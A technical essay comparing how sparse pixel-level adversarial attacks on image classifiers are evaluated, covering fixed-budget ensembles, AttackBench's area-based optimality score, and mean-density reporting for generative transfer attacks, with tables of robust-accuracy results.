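With the pixel limit on VGG, the white-box attack PGD0 failed on 13.0% of the images, while Sparse-RS failed on 1.8%. The result was surprising because Sparse-RS uses only the model's scores, while white-box attacks have access to its gradients.

The lead over SparseFool with the colour-value limit is even larger, at 49 points, but it is a poor guide to how far ahead Sparse-RS was. The VGG network misclassifies about 24% of the images without any attack, so a robust error of 43.6% means SparseFool succeeded on only about a quarter of the rest. Sparse-RS's lead over PDPGD was 3.2 points on VGG and 1.6 points, or eight images out of 500, on ResNet.

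Some of the competitors were also a poor fit for the test. Croce and colleagues point out that SAPF, another white-box attack in the comparison, changes at least 30,000 colour values on average in its own paper. However, they tuned several others, including SparseFool and FMN, to do well on this measure.

In the targeted version of the test, with random target classes and $k=150$, Sparse-RS no longer had the highest success rate in every comparison. With the pixel limit, it succeeded on 98.2% of images on VGG, compared with 62.8% for PGD0. With the limit on colour values, PDPGD's success rate was higher than that of Sparse-RS by 2 percentage points on VGG and 14 on ResNet.

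White-box attacks have improved since then. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that at $k=50$ on XCiT, an adversarially trained ImageNet transformer, Sparse-RS left 40.3% of the images unbroken and the better version of Sparse-PGD left 30.5%. The white-box attacks in the 2022 comparison therefore seem to have used their gradients badly, and their results didn't show that gradients are useless to a sparse attack.

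### Counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it

Since every attack gives an upper bound, an experimenter can run several and combine them image by image. Let $b_{ij}$ equal 1 if the model mislabels image $i$ under attack $j$, and 0 otherwise. The robust accuracy under the whole ensemble is

$$\hat A_{\text{ens}}(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j}(1-b_{ij})\ \le\ \min_j \hat A_j(k),$$

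where $\hat A_j(k)$ is the robust accuracy under attack $j$ alone. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. This can't make the model look worse than it is, because behind each broken image there is an actual set of at most $k$ changed pixels that causes an error.

Zhong and Liu's ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack, uses a fixed budget of $k$ pixels for every image. It combines Sparse-RS with two versions of Sparse-PGD, each run for up to 10,000 iterations. The "projected" version of Sparse-PGD updates the colours of only the $k$ pixels it has currently selected, while the "unprojected" version updates those of all pixels, including ones it might select later. Once one attack has broken an image, the others skip it, which saves time without changing the result.

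These are some of Zhong and Liu's results on CIFAR-10 at $k=20$. They are robust accuracies, so here a lower number means a stronger attack. The first three models were adversarially trained against L∞ (which limits the largest colour change), L2 and L1 attacks, respectively. The last, sAT, was trained against Sparse-PGD.

| Model | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Ensemble |
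|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained (PORT) | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| L2-trained (PORT) | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| L1-trained (APGD) | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| sAT | 36.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% |

Each of the three attacks is the strongest on at least one model. On the L2-trained model, the ensemble breaks about 90 more of the 10,000 test images than the best single attack. The last row shows that testing with only one kind of attack can overstate robustness. If Zhong and Liu had tested sAT with Sparse-PGD alone, its robust accuracy would have seemed about 75%, more than twice the 36.2% that Sparse-RS leaves. Training against Sparse-PGD seems to have made the model's gradients misleading, but Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients.

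The gap is even larger for a model trained with PGD0. Its robust accuracy is 61.1% against PGD0 and 4.5% against the ensemble.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes sparse-AutoAttack as the most powerful sparse attack. Under the worst-case rule, however, adding another attack, or another random restart of the same one, can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. An ensemble's result therefore depends on how much searching it does, and sparse-AutoAttack runs three searches where a single attack runs one.

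### Replacing the ensemble with one attack

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests whether a single attack could replace the ensemble. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) works like Sparse-RS, except that the gradient guides which pixels it tries and what colours it gives them. It still keeps a swap only if the loss improves, and this rule matters most. When GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy under the attack was 9 to 29 points higher.

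The main experiment has 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 settings are a standard network at $k=5$ and $k=10$, and eleven adversarially trained networks at $k=20$. Nine of the eleven come from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. The ImageNet settings are five models at $k=50$, with extra runs at $k=20$ and $k=100$. Each setting uses 1,000 or 2,000 images, none of which were used to tune GRS.

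The paper compares two attacks using McNemar's test, which counts only the images that one attack breaks and the other doesn't. If the attacks were equally strong, these images should split about evenly. On sTRADES, another model that Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD, GRS broke 100 images that the ensemble missed and the ensemble broke 33 that GRS missed, a split that equally strong attacks would almost never produce by chance.

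GRS was significantly stronger than the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble in eight settings, level with it in nine and weaker in one, with less than half the maximum computation. It was weaker on an L2-trained ResNet-18, where it left 6.4% of the images unbroken and the ensemble left 4.7%. The paper also reports that GRS is stronger than the ensemble or within one point of it in 17 of the 18 settings, but one point is a loose standard when robust accuracy is this low. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, GRS counts as within a point even though it left 33 of 1,000 images unbroken and the ensemble left 26.

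GRS doesn't make the ensemble redundant either. On XCiT at $k=50$, 28.4% of the images survived the ensemble and 26.4% survived GRS, but only 23.4% survived both.

The same experiments include sigma-zero and PGD0. On the nine RobustBench CIFAR-10 models, sigma-zero left 19% to 37% of images unbroken, PGD0 left 15% to 30%, and the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble left about 5% to 14%. The first two attacks left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as the ensemble did.

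Part of sigma-zero's gap may come from the test setup. Sigma-zero ran without a budget, and an image counted as broken if the final result differed from the original in at most 20 pixels. Sigma-zero counts colour values, so its objective doesn't favour packing changes into few pixels. This can't explain PGD0's gap, because PGD0 works in pixels and is given $k$.

On ImageNet, sigma-zero came much closer. The table gives the robust accuracy at $k=50$.

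| ImageNet model | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Sigma-zero | PGD0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 26.7% |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 36.6% |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 29.7% |
| XCiT | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 55.1% |

On the Wong model, sigma-zero even broke slightly more images than the ensemble. PGD0 broke far fewer images on all five models. So a size-minimising attack can do well on a fixed-budget test, and an attack given the budget in advance can do badly.

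### One budget or several

The obvious objection is that the choice of $k$ looks arbitrary. Croce and colleagues use 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 (2.3% of the image) and 50 pixels on ImageNet (0.1%). Zhong and Liu use 20 on CIFAR-10 (2.0%), 200 on a 100-class version of ImageNet (0.4%) and 600 on traffic signs resized to 224 by 224 (1.2%). These numbers look more like conventions than estimates of what a real attacker could do.

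A single budget can also mislead readers about which model is more robust. The next table shows the share of images that survive both sparse-AutoAttack and GRS on each of the five ImageNet models.

| ImageNet model | $k=20$ | $k=50$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 14.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
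| XCiT | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

At 20 pixels, the standard network looks about as robust as the adversarially trained Wong model, but at 50 pixels, three times as many images survive on the Wong model. Testing only at $k=20$ would not show how quickly the standard network loses its robustness. Its good result at 20 pixels may partly reflect its ordinary accuracy, because adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat worse on unaltered images, and robust accuracy includes those errors.

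The budget can also be too large to separate two attacks. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, GRS and the ensemble both leave 0.1% of the images unbroken at $k=10$, so results at this budget provide almost no evidence about which is better.

Supporters of fixed budgets can reply that an experimenter can test several. Each budget then gets its own search, and each result is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy at that $k$. Croce and Hein tested PGD0 at ten budgets this way. The GRS experiments cover three budgets on ImageNet, but most of the main CIFAR-10 results are for $k=20$ only. A separate CIFAR-10 comparison covers an earlier version of GRS on four models, at budgets from 3 to 30 pixels. That version was significantly better than the ensemble in three cases and significantly worse in none.

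Running a new search for every budget is slow, though. Zhong and Liu report that sparse-AutoAttack took 148 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at $k=20$ on one graphics processor, so five budgets at that speed would take about 12 hours. That run was on sTRADES, where most images survive and every attack has to run to its limit. On three models that are easier to break, and with a newer processor, the GRS paper reports 9 to 12 minutes per 1,000 images for sparse-AutoAttack and under three for GRS.

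Small budgets tend to take the most computation for the same reason. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the ensemble failed to break 443 of 1,000 images on one L∞-trained model at 5 pixels, 236 at 10, 108 at 15 and 7 at 30. Across the four budgets, all three attacks ran to their limit without success in 794 cases, more than half of them at 5 pixels. Starting with the smallest budget and skipping broken images at the larger ones would probably save little time, because the attacks would have broken most of those images quickly anyway. A size-minimising attack avoids repeating the run at each budget.

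## The case for the whole curve and the smallest perturbation

For every image that a model classifies correctly, there is a smallest number of pixels that must be changed to make the model err. That number depends only on the image and the model, so defining it doesn't require a threshold. People who favour the whole curve judge an attack by how close it comes to that number on each image, and they want papers to show the success rate at every threshold.

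### Why one threshold is not enough

An attack's success rate at 20 pixels is a poor guide to its rate at 10 or 40, and the usual budgets are mostly conventions. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Frontiers*, "Robustness is a function, not a point". If one attack's success curve lies above another's at every threshold, it is the better attack. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on the threshold. The full curves show whether and where they cross, which success rates at a single threshold cannot.

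The far end of the curve also helps reveal faulty attacks. An attacker who may change every pixel can replace the image with a picture of something else, so any working attack should reach 100% once the threshold is large enough. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of white-box attacks, therefore reports each attack's success rate with no limit on the size of the change. VFGA, a fast sparse attack, reached only 63.6% on ImageNet. Someone who saw only a low success rate at 50 pixels couldn't tell whether the model was robust or the attack had failed.

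A size-minimising attack gives the whole curve from one run per image. A fixed-budget attack needs a new search for each budget, though it doesn't have to try all of them. AttackBench starts with a budget of 100, halves it after a success and doubles it after a failure. Once it has one budget that fails and one that works, it keeps trying the midpoint. Suppose an attack needs 30 changes on some image. It succeeds at 100 and 50, fails at 25, succeeds at 37 and 31, fails at 28 and 29, and succeeds at 30, which makes eight searches for one image. (This assumes that an attack which works at one budget also works at every larger one, which a randomised attack may not.)

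AttackBench allows ten of these searches within the computation limit that a size-minimising attack can use on a single search, so each gets about a tenth of the steps. Getting the whole curve from a fixed-budget attack takes extra computation, though a supporter of fixed budgets could fairly complain that splitting the limit this way gives each search too few steps.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

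AttackBench gives every attack the same models, the same images and at most 2,000 calls to the model per image, counting forward and backward passes together. An attack that makes one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the calls. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but can't improve its result. The wrapper also records the smallest successful change to each image, because some implementations return their last attempt instead of their best.

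Cinà and colleagues then build a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. The curve shows the model's robust accuracy against these perturbations at each perturbation size. It stands in for the curve that the true minimum perturbations would give, since those are unknown.

The score, called local optimality, compares the area under an attack's robust accuracy curve with the area under the reference curve:

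$$\mathrm{LO}(a)=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ is its robust accuracy when attack $a$ may make changes of size up to $\varepsilon$, and $\rho_*(\varepsilon)$ is its robust accuracy under the reference. The upper limit $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest size at which the reference breaks every image. An attack that matches the reference everywhere scores 1, and one that breaks nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. The attack's average score over several models is its global optimality, which determines its rank.

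(The version that Cinà and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 prints $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ where the formula above has $\rho$. Read as the reference's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$, this would be zero, and weaker attacks would get higher scores. The extended version, revised in May 2025, has the plain $\rho$.)

This invented example has five images, and the model misclassifies the first without any attack. The numbers are the smallest changes, in pixels, that each attack found.

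| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 4 | 6 | 35 | 40 |
| Attack B | 0 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 40 |
| Reference | 0 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

The reference breaks the last image at 40 pixels, so $\varepsilon_0=40$. The clean accuracy is 0.8, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0=32$. The area under a robust accuracy curve equals the average pixel count, because each image stays unbroken until the threshold reaches its count. For A this is $(0+4+6+35+40)/5=17$, for B it is also 17, and for the reference it is 13.2. Both attacks therefore score

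$$\frac{32-17}{32-13.2}=\frac{15}{18.8}\approx 0.80.$$

The score has a simpler form that makes it easier to interpret. If $d_{a,i}$ is the size of the change that attack $a$ found for image $i$, and $d_{*,i}$ is the size in the reference, then

$$\mathrm{LO}(a)=\frac{\sum_i \max(\varepsilon_0-d_{a,i},\,0)}{\sum_i(\varepsilon_0-d_{*,i})},$$

where both sums run over the images that the model classifies correctly at the start. Each image earns credit for every pixel by which the attack stays below $\varepsilon_0$. For A that gives $36+34+5+0=75$, and for the reference 94, which is 0.80 again. Put another way, the score is the attack's average success rate divided by the reference's, with all thresholds from zero to $\varepsilon_0$ weighted equally.

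### The ranking of sparse attacks

The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. It tests them on five CIFAR-10 models with all 10,000 test images and on four ImageNet models with 5,000 images. All the attacks are untargeted and use gradients. The paper reports 815 experiments, but multiplying the numbers of implementations and models it lists gives 650.

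Only six of the 102 implementations are sparse attacks. The table gives the global optimality of the five attacks they represent.

| Sparse attack | Search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-zero | Size-minimising | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| FMN | Size-minimising | 85.3% | 87.5% |
| VFGA | Size-minimising | 80.2% | 71.2% |
| PGD0 | Fixed budget | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| PDPGD | Size-minimising | 39.3% | 53.6% |

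Sigma-zero leads by a wide margin and comes first on all nine models. Its score of 99.8% on ImageNet means that the reference there consists almost entirely of its own results, or of results no better than them. Some of the benchmark's developers also designed sigma-zero and FMN, the top two attacks. A replication by another group would be more convincing, though the overlap isn't evidence of bias, since the code is public.

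VFGA's ImageNet score in the table looks wrong. The extended version also plots the curves for each model with the scores next to them, and VFGA's four scores there (57.4%, 58.1%, 43.0% and 29.2%) average 46.9%, which would put it fourth, behind PDPGD. The other four attacks' averages match the table. VFGA is the only one of the five that failed on many ImageNet images, so the cause may be how the code behind the table handles failures.

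Other results in the extended version suggest the same problem. The TorchAttacks library's version of APGD, an attack on dense perturbations, made one forward call per image and didn't break any image that the model had classified correctly. Its score should therefore be 0, but the tables for L2 perturbations list 56% to 71%, depending on the model. The formula counts a failure as a change of size $\varepsilon_0$ or more, but the published scores don't seem to follow this rule consistently. This doesn't affect Sigma-zero's first place, because that attack succeeded on every image.

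PGD0's low AttackBench score probably exaggerates its weakness, although its poor results in fixed-budget tests suggest that it really is a weak attack. AttackBench counts changes to single colour values, while PGD0 in its original form selects whole pixels. If the benchmark ran it in that form, each selected pixel would usually count as three changes. PGD0 also had to split its calls over ten budgets.

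The missing attacks matter more than these details. The benchmark leaves out Sparse-RS because it uses no gradients, and it also lacks Sparse-PGD. The ranking therefore can't show whether sigma-zero is better than the attacks that did best at fixed budgets. In the GRS experiments, sigma-zero was well behind those attacks on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels.

### Different code for the same attack

Cinà and colleagues ran every implementation they could find because a library's version of an attack may differ from the original. The differences were large. For L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with the version in ART, a widely used library. ART's version restarts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra restarts use up the calls at the first few budgets, so the attack never tries smaller budgets.

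The benchmark's rules partly explain that gap. With unlimited calls, five restarts can only help. Cinà and colleagues kept every implementation's default settings, so the score measures the attack together with its defaults and the call limit. The score reflects what a user who installs the library would get, but it isn't a fair test of the algorithm.

An attack's original code isn't always the best version either. On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9% for L2 perturbations and 97% for L∞ perturbations, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. AdvLib's version uses a different loss function by default, which may explain part of the gap.

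Some of the code crashes. One library's DeepFool fails if an image's label equals the number of classes. The original code for the BB attack stops if any image in the batch isn't misclassified after the first step. Foolbox's version of FMN for sparse perturbations also crashes. Cinà and colleagues suggest that such faults may have inflated published results, since a new attack looks better if its competitors run badly.

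There is little evidence on how much implementations of the same sparse attack differ. FMN is the only sparse attack with two working implementations in AttackBench. They score within three points of each other on every model, and identically on one CIFAR-10 model. The large gaps between implementations are all in attacks that produce dense perturbations. AttackBench doesn't show that sparse attacks have similar problems, though it would be reasonable to expect them.

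### How sigma-zero's designers evaluate it

In the sigma-zero paper, Cinà and colleagues report the success rate at several budgets and the median number of changed colour values, counting failures as infinite. They don't use an area score. They test on 18 models, using the full test sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and 1,000 ImageNet images.

They also report each attack's average running time per image, average number of forward and backward passes, and GPU memory use. Running time and memory matter because some of the more accurate sparse attacks become too slow or need too much memory to run on ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues report that sigma-zero beats its competitors in success rate, size of change and speed. Their main comparison gives each attack 1,000 steps, and further tests use 100, 2,500 and 5,000 steps, which helps show whether the ranking depends on the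 step limit.

Several success rates and a median are easier to read than an area score. A reader who cares about a limit of 50 colour values can look up the rate at 50. But the rates and the median give only a few points on the curve.

The median would also stay the same if the attack needed ten times as many changes on every image above it. In the sigma-zero paper, an image that the model already misclassifies counts as needing zero changes. If a model's clean accuracy is 65.5%, as for one of the models in AttackBench, 34.5% of the test images are zeros, and the median number of changes is enough for only about a quarter of the correctly classified images. The other three quarters could need many more changes without affecting the median. On a model with a clean accuracy below 50%, the median is zero for every attack.

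### Combining size-minimising attacks

If the aim is to find the smallest change to each image, there is no reason to rely on one attack. In a July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues build ensembles of size-minimising attacks and, for each image, keep the smallest change that any member finds. The paper covers L0, L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations. Its attack optimality index is AttackBench's score under a new name, applied to ensembles as well as single attacks.

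The L0 pool consists of sigma-zero, FMN and PDPGD. Each can also restart from five random points or steer towards one of the nine most likely wrong classes, though any misclassification still counts. A greedy procedure divides a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 calls per image among the attacks. At each step, it gives more calls to whichever attack raises the average index most per added call. With 4,000 calls, sigma-zero and its restarts get 80% of them. With 12,000, sigma-zero still gets 71%, now including runs steered towards particular classes.

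Scionis and colleagues chose the allocation on 17 models and tested it on 13 others, where the largest L0 ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8%. The allocation therefore carries over well to new models. The reference for these scores is the full pool with every attack run to its limit of 1,000 calls, so 12,000 calls recover nearly everything the pool can find. The index can't measure how much the pool itself misses.

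A useful test of this view is to compare ensembles built for the whole curve with AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget ensemble for dense perturbations, at AutoAttack's usual budgets on the 13 new models. The 12,000-call ensembles match or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models for L2, on 10 for L1, and on only 5 for L∞, where AutoAttack is ahead by 0.2 points on average. So aiming at the whole curve sacrifices little performance at the usual budget, at least with enough calls (AutoAttack used at most about 7,000). AutoAttack doesn't cover L0, so the same comparison can't be made there.

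### Curves that cross beyond the usual budget

Scionis and colleagues show two pairs of models whose robust accuracy curves cross beyond AutoAttack's reference budget. On CIFAR-10 with L2 perturbations, the first model keeps 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the reference budget of 0.5, and the second keeps 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model is more robust. The other pair is on ImageNet with L∞ perturbations, where one model leads by 53.9% to 45.2% at the reference budget but falls behind at larger budgets. This is the only such L∞ crossing they observed.

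Crossings are more common when counted at any budget, before or after the reference. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at ten budgets. For L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places, and for L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

These results support showing the whole curve, but they concern rankings of models under dense perturbations, not how often the curves of two sparse attacks cross on the same model. These are separate questions, since one model can lose robustness faster than another even if the same attack is the best on both at every budget.

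The CIFAR-10 pair also shows that an area score can hide a large difference at a single budget. Scionis and colleagues rank models by a defence optimality index, which is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under a best-case curve. The best-case curve uses, for each image, the largest change that any model in the pool withstands. The first model leads by 12 points at the usual budget but scores 59.5% on this index, slightly below the second model's 60.4%. The index alone would be a poor guide for someone who expects an attacker to stay near the usual budget.

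### What an area score depends on

The same thing happens with attacks A and B in the invented example. Both score 0.80, but if the images are from CIFAR-10, their success rates differ at the usual thresholds. At 1% (10 pixels), A succeeds on two of the four correctly classified images and B on none. At 2% (20 pixels), A still succeeds on two, while B succeeds on three. The choice of attack therefore matters at both thresholds, though the equal scores would suggest that it doesn't.

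An area score also still involves a choice of thresholds, since it gives every threshold up to $\varepsilon_0$ the same weight. On one adversarially trained ImageNet transformer in AttackBench, the plotted curves for sparse attacks run to about 1,750 colour values, while the common budget of 50 pixels allows at most 150. The success rate never falls as the threshold rises, so at least 91% of an attack's area score on that model comes from thresholds above 150. An attack could have the highest success rate at every budget that people normally test and still get a lower area score than another attack.

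One very hard image can change the scale of the score. Suppose both attacks had needed 200 pixels instead of 40 on image 5 in the example. The limit $\varepsilon_0$ would rise to 200, and both scores would go from 0.80 to 0.97, although the attacks would be no better on any image. The real scores show a similar pattern. PGD0 scores 43% and 51% on the two CIFAR-10 models whose plotted curves end below about 40 changed values, and 91% and 87% on the two whose curves run to about 350 and 400. Some of the difference may come from PGD0's search, which always starts at a budget of 100. Still, averaging such scores over models is risky, because a given gap between two attacks counts for more on some models than on others.

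Adding a third attack can change how the first two compare. Suppose a new attack breaks image 5 with 20 pixels and fails on the rest. Now $\varepsilon_0=20$, and any result of 20 pixels or more adds nothing to an attack's score. Attacks A and B were tied, but A's score rises to $30/34\approx 0.88$ and B's falls to $15/34\approx 0.44$. AttackBench recomputes all its scores whenever a new attack improves the reference, so a score from the benchmark can be interpreted only alongside the pool of attacks it came from.

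The quality of the pool is the most serious limit for sparse attacks. Every attack in both pools relies on gradients, which seem to be misleading on some models, such as sAT. If a pool has no gradient-free attack like Sparse-RS, its reference can be far from the true minimum on such a model, and a mediocre attack can score close to 100%.

The 2026 paper includes two models that Zhong and Liu trained to resist sparse attacks. Of all 30 models, these two give the L0 ensemble its lowest scores with 4,000 calls, at 91.1% and 92.5%. More calls raise both scores to about 98%, but the scores are still measured only against the same gradient-based pool. One of the two models ranks first among the CIFAR-10 models for L0 robustness, and Sparse-RS might well lower its measured robustness. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool doesn't faithfully test models that hide their gradients. They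 say black-box attacks could be added to the pool, since the method needs only a distance for each image.

Most of these problems come from reducing the curve to one number. For every image, AttackBench stores the size of the change, the number of calls used, and a code that identifies the image. With those records, anyone can recompute the success rate at the threshold they care about, add a stronger attack to the reference, or check whether an attack's lead comes from easy or hard images.

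## The case for average density, and what it hides

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial image using one model, the source, and uses it against another model without querying the second. Several recent sparse versions use a neural network trained to produce the changes. Papers on these attacks usually report the success rate with the mean density, the perturbed fraction of each image averaged over the test images.

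### How a generator makes a sparse change

*Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced TSAA, the first of three such attacks that matter here. Its generator compresses the image with an encoder and passes the result to two decoders. One decoder outputs a colour change $r$ for every pixel. The other gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which produces a mask $m$. The change to the image is the pixel-by-pixel product $\delta=r\odot m$.

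Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\|m\|_1+\lambda_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quant}}.$$

The first term is the source model's remaining margin in favor of the correct class, and it is zero once the model misclassifies the image. The second is roughly the number of changed pixels, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. The third keeps the scores close to 0 or 1, so that rounding them does little harm. After training on the whole ImageNet training set, the generator needs one forward pass per image, which takes about 6 milliseconds. On the same source model, GreedyFool takes between 7 and 63 seconds, depending on its settings.

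*Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduces EGS-TSSA, which keeps this design but confines the changes to the blocks of the image that matter most to the source model's classification. GPG (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead steers the colour changes towards those that PGD, a standard gradient attack, produces for each class. Song and Jung (2026) describe GPG this way in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, which compares all three attacks.

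### Why papers on these attacks report a mean

A size-minimising attack stops as soon as it fools the source model, which is usually too early for the attack to transfer. With Inception-v3 as the source, the default GreedyFool changed 0.11% of the pixels on average and fooled the source on every image, but it fooled a ResNet-50 on only 2.16% of them. When He and colleagues let it keep adding pixels until the source was wrong by a wide margin, it changed 0.67% of the pixels and fooled the ResNet-50 on 15.09% of images. TSAA fooled the ResNet-50 on 63.76% while changing an average of 0.46% of the pixels. The smallest change that fools the source is therefore a poor measure of a transfer attack, and the attacker can't search for the smallest change that fools the target without querying the target.

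A fixed budget doesn't suit a generator either, because the number of pixels it changes depends on its training. The only control is the coefficient $\lambda$, and its effect is hard to predict. These are He and colleagues' results for TSAA when each colour value may change by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Mean density | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 39.26% | 86.84% |
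| 0.00001 | 27.54% | 70.90% |
| 0.0001 | 14.47% | 45.32% |
| 0.0002 | 7.98% | 32.82% |

Raising $\lambda$ tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, roughly halves the density, and doubling it to 0.0002 roughly halves the density again. Ming and colleagues found that if $\lambda$ is too large, the changes vanish after a few training iterations. They therefore train without the pixel penalty at first and add it in a second stage.

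The usual practice is to train a generator, measure its mean density, and adjust the competing attacks to match. He et al. gave PGD0 a pixel budget close to TSAA's density and tuned SparseFool and GreedyFool until their averages were similar. The mean is at least easy to compute, since a generator changes some number of pixels in every image whether or not the attack works, so nobody has to decide what count to give a failure.

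A better argument for the mean is that the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the same penalty per changed pixel in every image. Once the source model misclassifies an image, changing more pixels adds to the penalty without any gain. If the model still classifies the image correctly, changing another pixel may help the attack enough to justify the penalty. Applying a uniform penalty is the standard way to allocate a limited total, so a generator trained with this loss is in effect working under a limit on the average number of changed pixels.

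An attacker could conceivably face a limit shared across inputs. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and He, 2023) studies "distributional" threat models, which let the attacker change some inputs more than others instead of bounding every input equally. Its attacks include PGD as a special case and usually change every pixel, so they support the general idea of a shared limit more than a shared limit on the number of changed pixels.

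Transfer attacks can be tested with a fixed pixel limit per image. Zhong and Liu ran transfer tests between two CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 20 pixels for every image. When attacks generated on a VGG11 were tested on a ResNet-18, Sparse-RS succeeded on 28.4% of images, and the two versions of Sparse-PGD succeeded on 43.9% and 40.0%.

### What an average permits

A limit on the average is much looser than the same limit on each image. In the earlier example of ten CIFAR-10 images, the attack needed 5, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20, 40 and 90 pixels for nine of them and failed on the tenth. If every image must stay within 1% (10 pixels), the success rate is 40%. If only the average must stay within 1%, the attacker can change 102 pixels in total. Breaking the seven easiest images takes 79 pixels, so the attacker can reach a 70% success rate by leaving the other three unchanged. One of those seven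 images has 20 changed pixels, twice the stated level.

The average also gives little information about how many images exceed it. If nine images in ten have 11% of their pixels changed and the tenth has 1%, the mean density is 10%, but 90% of the images are above 10%. The mean puts only a weak limit on how many images can be far above it. If the mean is 10%, at most half of the images can have 20% or more of their pixels changed.

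If the threat model limits each image to 10% density, an attack reported at 10% average density can still exceed that limit on most images.

### The same attacks with a limit on each image

Song and Jung tested how much this matters in practice. They trained the three generators on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 as the source and a target density of 10%, again allowing each colour value to change by at most 10 out of 255. They attacked ten other models, five convolutional networks and five transformers (a newer family of image classifiers). They calculated the success rate only over images that the attacked model, or victim, classified correctly before the attack.

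GPG and TSAA beat every gradient-based attack on mean density. GPG averaged 32.99% on the convolutional networks and 9.08% on the transformers, and TSAA averaged 25.23% and 7.48%. The best gradient-based attack, the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, averaged 20.27% and 6.93%.

Song and Jung then counted an attack on an image as a success only if the change to that image stayed within a limit. They ran the gradient-based attacks separately for each limit. The table gives success rates averaged over all ten victims. The column without a limit averages the published means for the two model families.

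| Attack | Mean density | No limit per image | Within 10% | Within 11% | Within 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | 11.69% | 21.0% | 7.95% | 10.81% | 13.51% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 19.1% | 9.48% | 11.57% | 13.43% |
| TSAA | 10.86% | 16.4% | 6.41% | 8.94% | 11.41% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 9.99% | 13.6% | 13.60% | 14.25% | 14.81% |
| PGD0 | 10.00% | 12.8% | 12.82% | 13.12% | 13.65% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.99% | 10.1% | 10.06% | 10.36% | 10.75% |

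When each perturbation may change at most 10% of an image's pixels, all three generators have lower success rates than all three gradient-based attacks. Over 60% of the perturbations from GPG and TSAA exceed this limit and now count as failures. TSAA's success rate falls from 16.4% without a limit to 6.41% with it. The 37.4% of its perturbations that are within the limit fool the victim models about 17% of the time, almost the same rate as without a limit, so nearly all of the fall comes from perturbations that exceed it.

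The ranking of the generators changes too. GPG leads EGS-TSSA by two points with no sparsity limit, but trails it by 1.5 points at a 10% limit. They are level at 12%.

The comparison at 10% is slightly unfair to the generators because their mean densities were above 10%. GPG's mean exceeded 10% by 1.69 points, so many of its changes would have been over the limit even if their density had varied little from image to image. At 12%, all three means are below the limit, but the generators still trail PGD0 and the unprojected Sparse-PGD. GPG trails PGD0 by only 0.14 points there, which is too little to rank the two because the gradient-based attacks ran on 5,000 images, while the generators ran on all 50,000 validation images.

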